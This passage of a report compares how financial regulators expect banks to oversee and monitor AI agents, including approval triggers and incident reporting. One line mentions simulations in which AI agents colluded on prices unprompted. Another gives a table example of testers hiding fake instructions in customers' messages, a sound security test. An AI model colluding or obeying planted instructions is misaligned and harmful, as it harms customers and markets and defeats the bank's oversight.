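The Financial Stability Board covers agents explicitly, but its practices are voluntary. It calls them a menu, not an international standard, and they don't replace local law. DIGIT lists the 12 practices in the final report of 15 October 2026. The first four concern the whole organisation, and the other eight concern particular uses of AI. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations that don't come from the Board.

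| Practice | What it could mean for the card agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | The board decides whether it wants software to block customers' cards |
| 2. Governance and accountability | One named executive answers for the agent |
| 3. AI risk management | The agent has an inventory entry and appears in regular risk reports |
| 4. Organisational adaptability | The bank updates its policies and training as agents gain new powers |
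| 5. Risk assessment | Staff rate the agent before launch and again before it can issue refunds |
| 6. Technology selection | The bank checks whether a fixed rule and a fraud score would be enough |
| 7. Data governance | Staff keep the list of customers' known devices accurate |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | An investigator can find out why the agent blocked a card |
| 9. Performance management | Staff track wrong blocks and improper steps after launch |
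| 10. Human oversight | Refunds wait for an investigator's approval |
| 11. Cyber and ICT security | Testers hide fake instructions in customers' messages |
| 12. Third-party risk management | The bank has a plan for the day its model provider is unavailable |

Ongoing monitoring belongs mainly to practice 9, but it depends on several of the others. Staff can't monitor an agent that is missing from the inventory, and they can't do much about what they find if no executive is responsible for the agent.

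The Financial Stability Board wants institutions to apply the practices in proportion to their size, complexity and role in the financial system, and to how far they use AI in critical functions. A small lender with a drafting tool might need only some of them. This is sensible, but two banks could do very different amounts of monitoring and both claim to follow the Board.

*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), by Skadden, a law firm that advises financial institutions, predicts that the practices will influence supervision and suggests that firms compare their governance with them. Many national supervisors are FSB members, so they could copy a practice into their own guidance or use the list to prepare questions for banks.

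### What changed between June and October

The final text is firmer about agents than the June draft, mainly in calling for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear approval triggers.

Some points that news reports present as new were already in the June draft. *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, describes the final text as linking human oversight to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. The draft listed the same five factors and, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, also asked for human approval of high-risk actions, such as financial transactions above certain thresholds.

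The change to triggers could still matter, because a trigger doesn't have to be an amount. A bank could also require approval for a third refund to the same customer in one day, a payment to a new account, or any decision based only on a customer's message to close an alert.

The Board also removed the idea of treating agents as "synthetic employees". In October CNA, the same outlet under its current name, described this as a guideline that institutions should follow. Its June report described a weaker suggestion, that firms could consider adapting their human-resources controls to agents in this way. Some of those controls transfer well. For example, a bank removes an employee's logins when she leaves, and should do the same when it retires an agent. Others don't, because a software update can change an agent's behaviour even after three months of careful work.

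The Board's basic position on monitoring seems to have changed less. Both versions call for testing and ongoing monitoring in proportion to the materiality and risk of the use. But the final text warns that agents can change when they gain tools or receive new prompts, which strengthens the case for monitoring between scheduled reviews.

The Board said it strengthened its recommendations on agents because of comments on the draft, financial institutions' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. DIGIT reports that the Board also added material on documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The final text is no more binding than the draft.

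### Principles or detailed rules?

Large financial firms want the practices to stay flexible. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents big banks and other capital markets firms, argued in its response to the June draft that the practices should be principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral, and should not become prescriptive rules. JPMorganChase told the Board that it was "strongly aligned" with its approach. The FSB (2026) also lists the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks and the AI Standards Lab among the respondents.

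The best argument for principles is that detailed technical rules can quickly become impractical. A supervisor might once have required banks to set a language model's randomness to zero so that they could repeat its decisions, but a newer model that Han tested no longer offered that setting. Requiring a person to approve every action would also be impractical, since one busy agent could need dozens of reviewers.

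Principles also let a bank spend less time on harmless agents than on those that send money.

The main weakness of principles is that it's hard to show a bank has broken one. A bank could closely monitor its harmless agents, neglect the ones that can send money and still describe its monitoring as "proportionate". The bank managers who decide what is proportionate also bear the cost of doing more. Large banks have an interest in keeping that discretion, although this doesn't make their argument wrong.

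A supervisor could avoid much of this problem by prescribing results instead of methods. For example, it could require a bank to be able to stop any money-moving agent within five minutes and to prove this in a test twice a year. The bank could choose the technology, and an examiner could easily tell whether it had passed. Such a rule would still need exceptions, because stopping an agent halfway through a payment can do harm.

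Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, raises a different objection, that practices for individual firms are necessary but not sufficient because some risks appear only when many firms act at once. Its main example is a cryptocurrency crash in October 2025, when simultaneous selling by algorithms led to about $19.3 billion of forced liquidations and wiped out some 1.6 million accounts within an hour. It also cites simulations by Oxford researchers in which AI agents colluded on prices without anyone programming them to.

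The crash is an imperfect example because forced liquidations, which are automatic sales of positions bought with borrowed money, don't require AI. Simulated agents may also behave differently from the ones banks use. Still, only a supervisor, or perhaps an exchange, can see enough of the market to notice that many banks' agents are selling the same shares.

### EU law on credit scoring and technology risk

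The EU has gone furthest in turning AI monitoring into law, but it has postponed the main duties for banks to December 2027. These duties apply to AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, which the AI Act classifies as high-risk.

From then on, the provider of a credit-scoring system will have to build in automatic event logging and collect evidence on the system's performance after launch. A bank using the system will have to monitor it, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep any logs the bank controls for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. If the bank has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own use is both provider and user, so it has both sets of duties.

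To avoid duplication, the AI Act treats a bank that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law as having met the user's duty to monitor. How much the Act adds to monitoring in banks will therefore depend partly on how strictly supervisors interpret existing rules.

The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk by their purpose, so a traditional model, a language model and an agent are all high-risk if they assess whether someone can repay a loan. But the Act exempts AI used to detect financial fraud. An agent that detects fraud and blocks cards would therefore probably not be subject to the duties for high-risk systems, even though it can leave a customer unable to pay for food. A credit model that only advises a loan officer could be subject to them. If the bank also let the fraud agent cut customers' credit limits based on whether they seemed likely to repay, that use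 could make the agent high-risk.

Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to manage the risks of all their information technology, including AI. They must have ways to detect unusual activity promptly. They must also keep a register of their technology suppliers and plan how to leave those that support critical or important functions. Contracts for these functions must give the firm the right to monitor and audit the supplier. These rights would help a bank monitor a vendor's agent whose memory and tool use it can't otherwise see.

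Under DORA's detailed rules, a bank must send its first report of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. By comparison, 83 days passed between the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal and OpenAI's email to the agency responsible. But DORA's deadlines apply only once the bank becomes aware of the incident, so a bank with poor monitoring could let an agent misbehave for two months without missing them, though it might have broken the separate duty to detect unusual activity.

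### The UK, Singapore, Hong Kong and Australia

UK supervisors mostly apply general rules to AI. The Consumer Duty, a set of binding rules from the Financial Conduct Authority, requires firms to monitor the outcomes their retail customers receive. A bank therefore has to notice if its card agent unfairly blocks one group of customers, whether or not anyone classifies the agent as a model.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks' financial soundness, also has guidance on model risk, SS1/23. It took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, whereas the US definition covers only quantitative estimates, so the UK guidance can cover some generative and agentic systems that US regulators exclude. The guidance was not written specifically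 for agents, so a bank still has to decide how to validate an agent's sequence of actions.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on proposed AI risk management guidelines for all financial institutions, which deal directly with traditional AI, generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an AI inventory and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The rating would determine the controls over the lifecycle, including monitoring. The proposals resemble the Financial Stability Board's practices, as might be expected given that Ho Hern Shin of MAS led the Board's work on AI.

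Hong Kong's banking and securities regulators have issued separate circulars on AI. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority set out general principles for banks' use of AI in 2019, including ongoing monitoring. In August 2024 it asked banks to keep a person in control of decisions during the early stages of using generative AI with customers. The Securities and Futures Commission's November 2024 requirements for generative language models include testing, monitoring and human review of outputs in high-risk uses such as investment advice. The Commission's 2026 position on agents is more flexible, since it doesn't require a person to approve every action.

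Australia's binding standard for operational risk, CPS 230, has applied to banks since July 2025. Banks must monitor whether their controls work and manage the risks of important suppliers. They must also notify the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of an operational incident that is likely to have a material impact. Thousands of wrongful refunds issued by an agent could easily qualify. Like DORA, CPS 230 applies to agents because they are part of the bank's operations, and it doesn't specify what an action log should contain.

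### How much supervisors know about banks' AI

Most authorities lack even basic data on the industry's use of AI. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 24% collect such data, or about 31 authorities if all 130 regulators in the sample answered. Presumably fewer monitor whether banks' agents are under control, because that requires much more detailed information.

The Financial Stability Board reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. InfoCom's *Οι ρυθμιστές κρούουν τον κώδωνα του κινδύνου για την ΤΝ στις τράπεζες* (2025) reports that the Board found authorities were at a very early stage in monitoring AI adoption. They lacked common definitions of AI, had trouble comparing data between countries and struggled to judge how critical a service was to a firm. Cost and the opacity of many AI systems made monitoring harder.

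These difficulties apply less to a few simple questions, such as how many of a bank's agents can move money and how many of those the bank monitors. A supervisor would need to define only "agent", "move money" and "monitor", and would learn more about the danger to customers from the answers than from a general figure for AI adoption.

Because authorities know so little, they may also struggle to judge proportionality. An examiner who has seen only one bank's agents can't easily tell whether its monthly checks are normal or unusually lax.

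### Who expects what

| Source and force | Traditional AI | Generative AI | Agentic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2: non-enforceable guidance | Monitor performance, with effort depending on materiality | Excluded; use general risk management | Excluded; use general risk management, and be ready for examiners' questions |
| Financial Stability Board: voluntary practices | Test and monitor in proportion to materiality and risk | Same, with extra controls where outputs are hard to explain | Same, with approval triggers and more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses |
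| EU, AI Act: law, from December 2027 for credit scoring | Monitor and log systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness | Same, if used for that purpose | Same, if used for that purpose |
| EU, DORA: law in force | Detect unusual activity, report major incidents and oversee suppliers | Same | Same |
| UK, Consumer Duty: binding rules | Monitor outcomes for retail customers | Same | Same |
| UK, SS1/23: guidance for banks with approved capital models | Validate and monitor models | Same, where the system meets the definition of a model | Same, where the system meets the definition of a model |
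| Singapore, MAS: guidelines proposed in November 2025 | Keep an inventory, rate each use and apply controls over the lifecycle | Same | Same |
| Hong Kong: regulators' circulars and statements | Monitor continuously under the 2019 principles | Keep people in control of early customer-facing uses; review high-risk outputs | Match controls to permissions and potential impact, in securities firms |
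| Australia, CPS 230: binding standard | Monitor operational controls and report material incidents | Same | Same |
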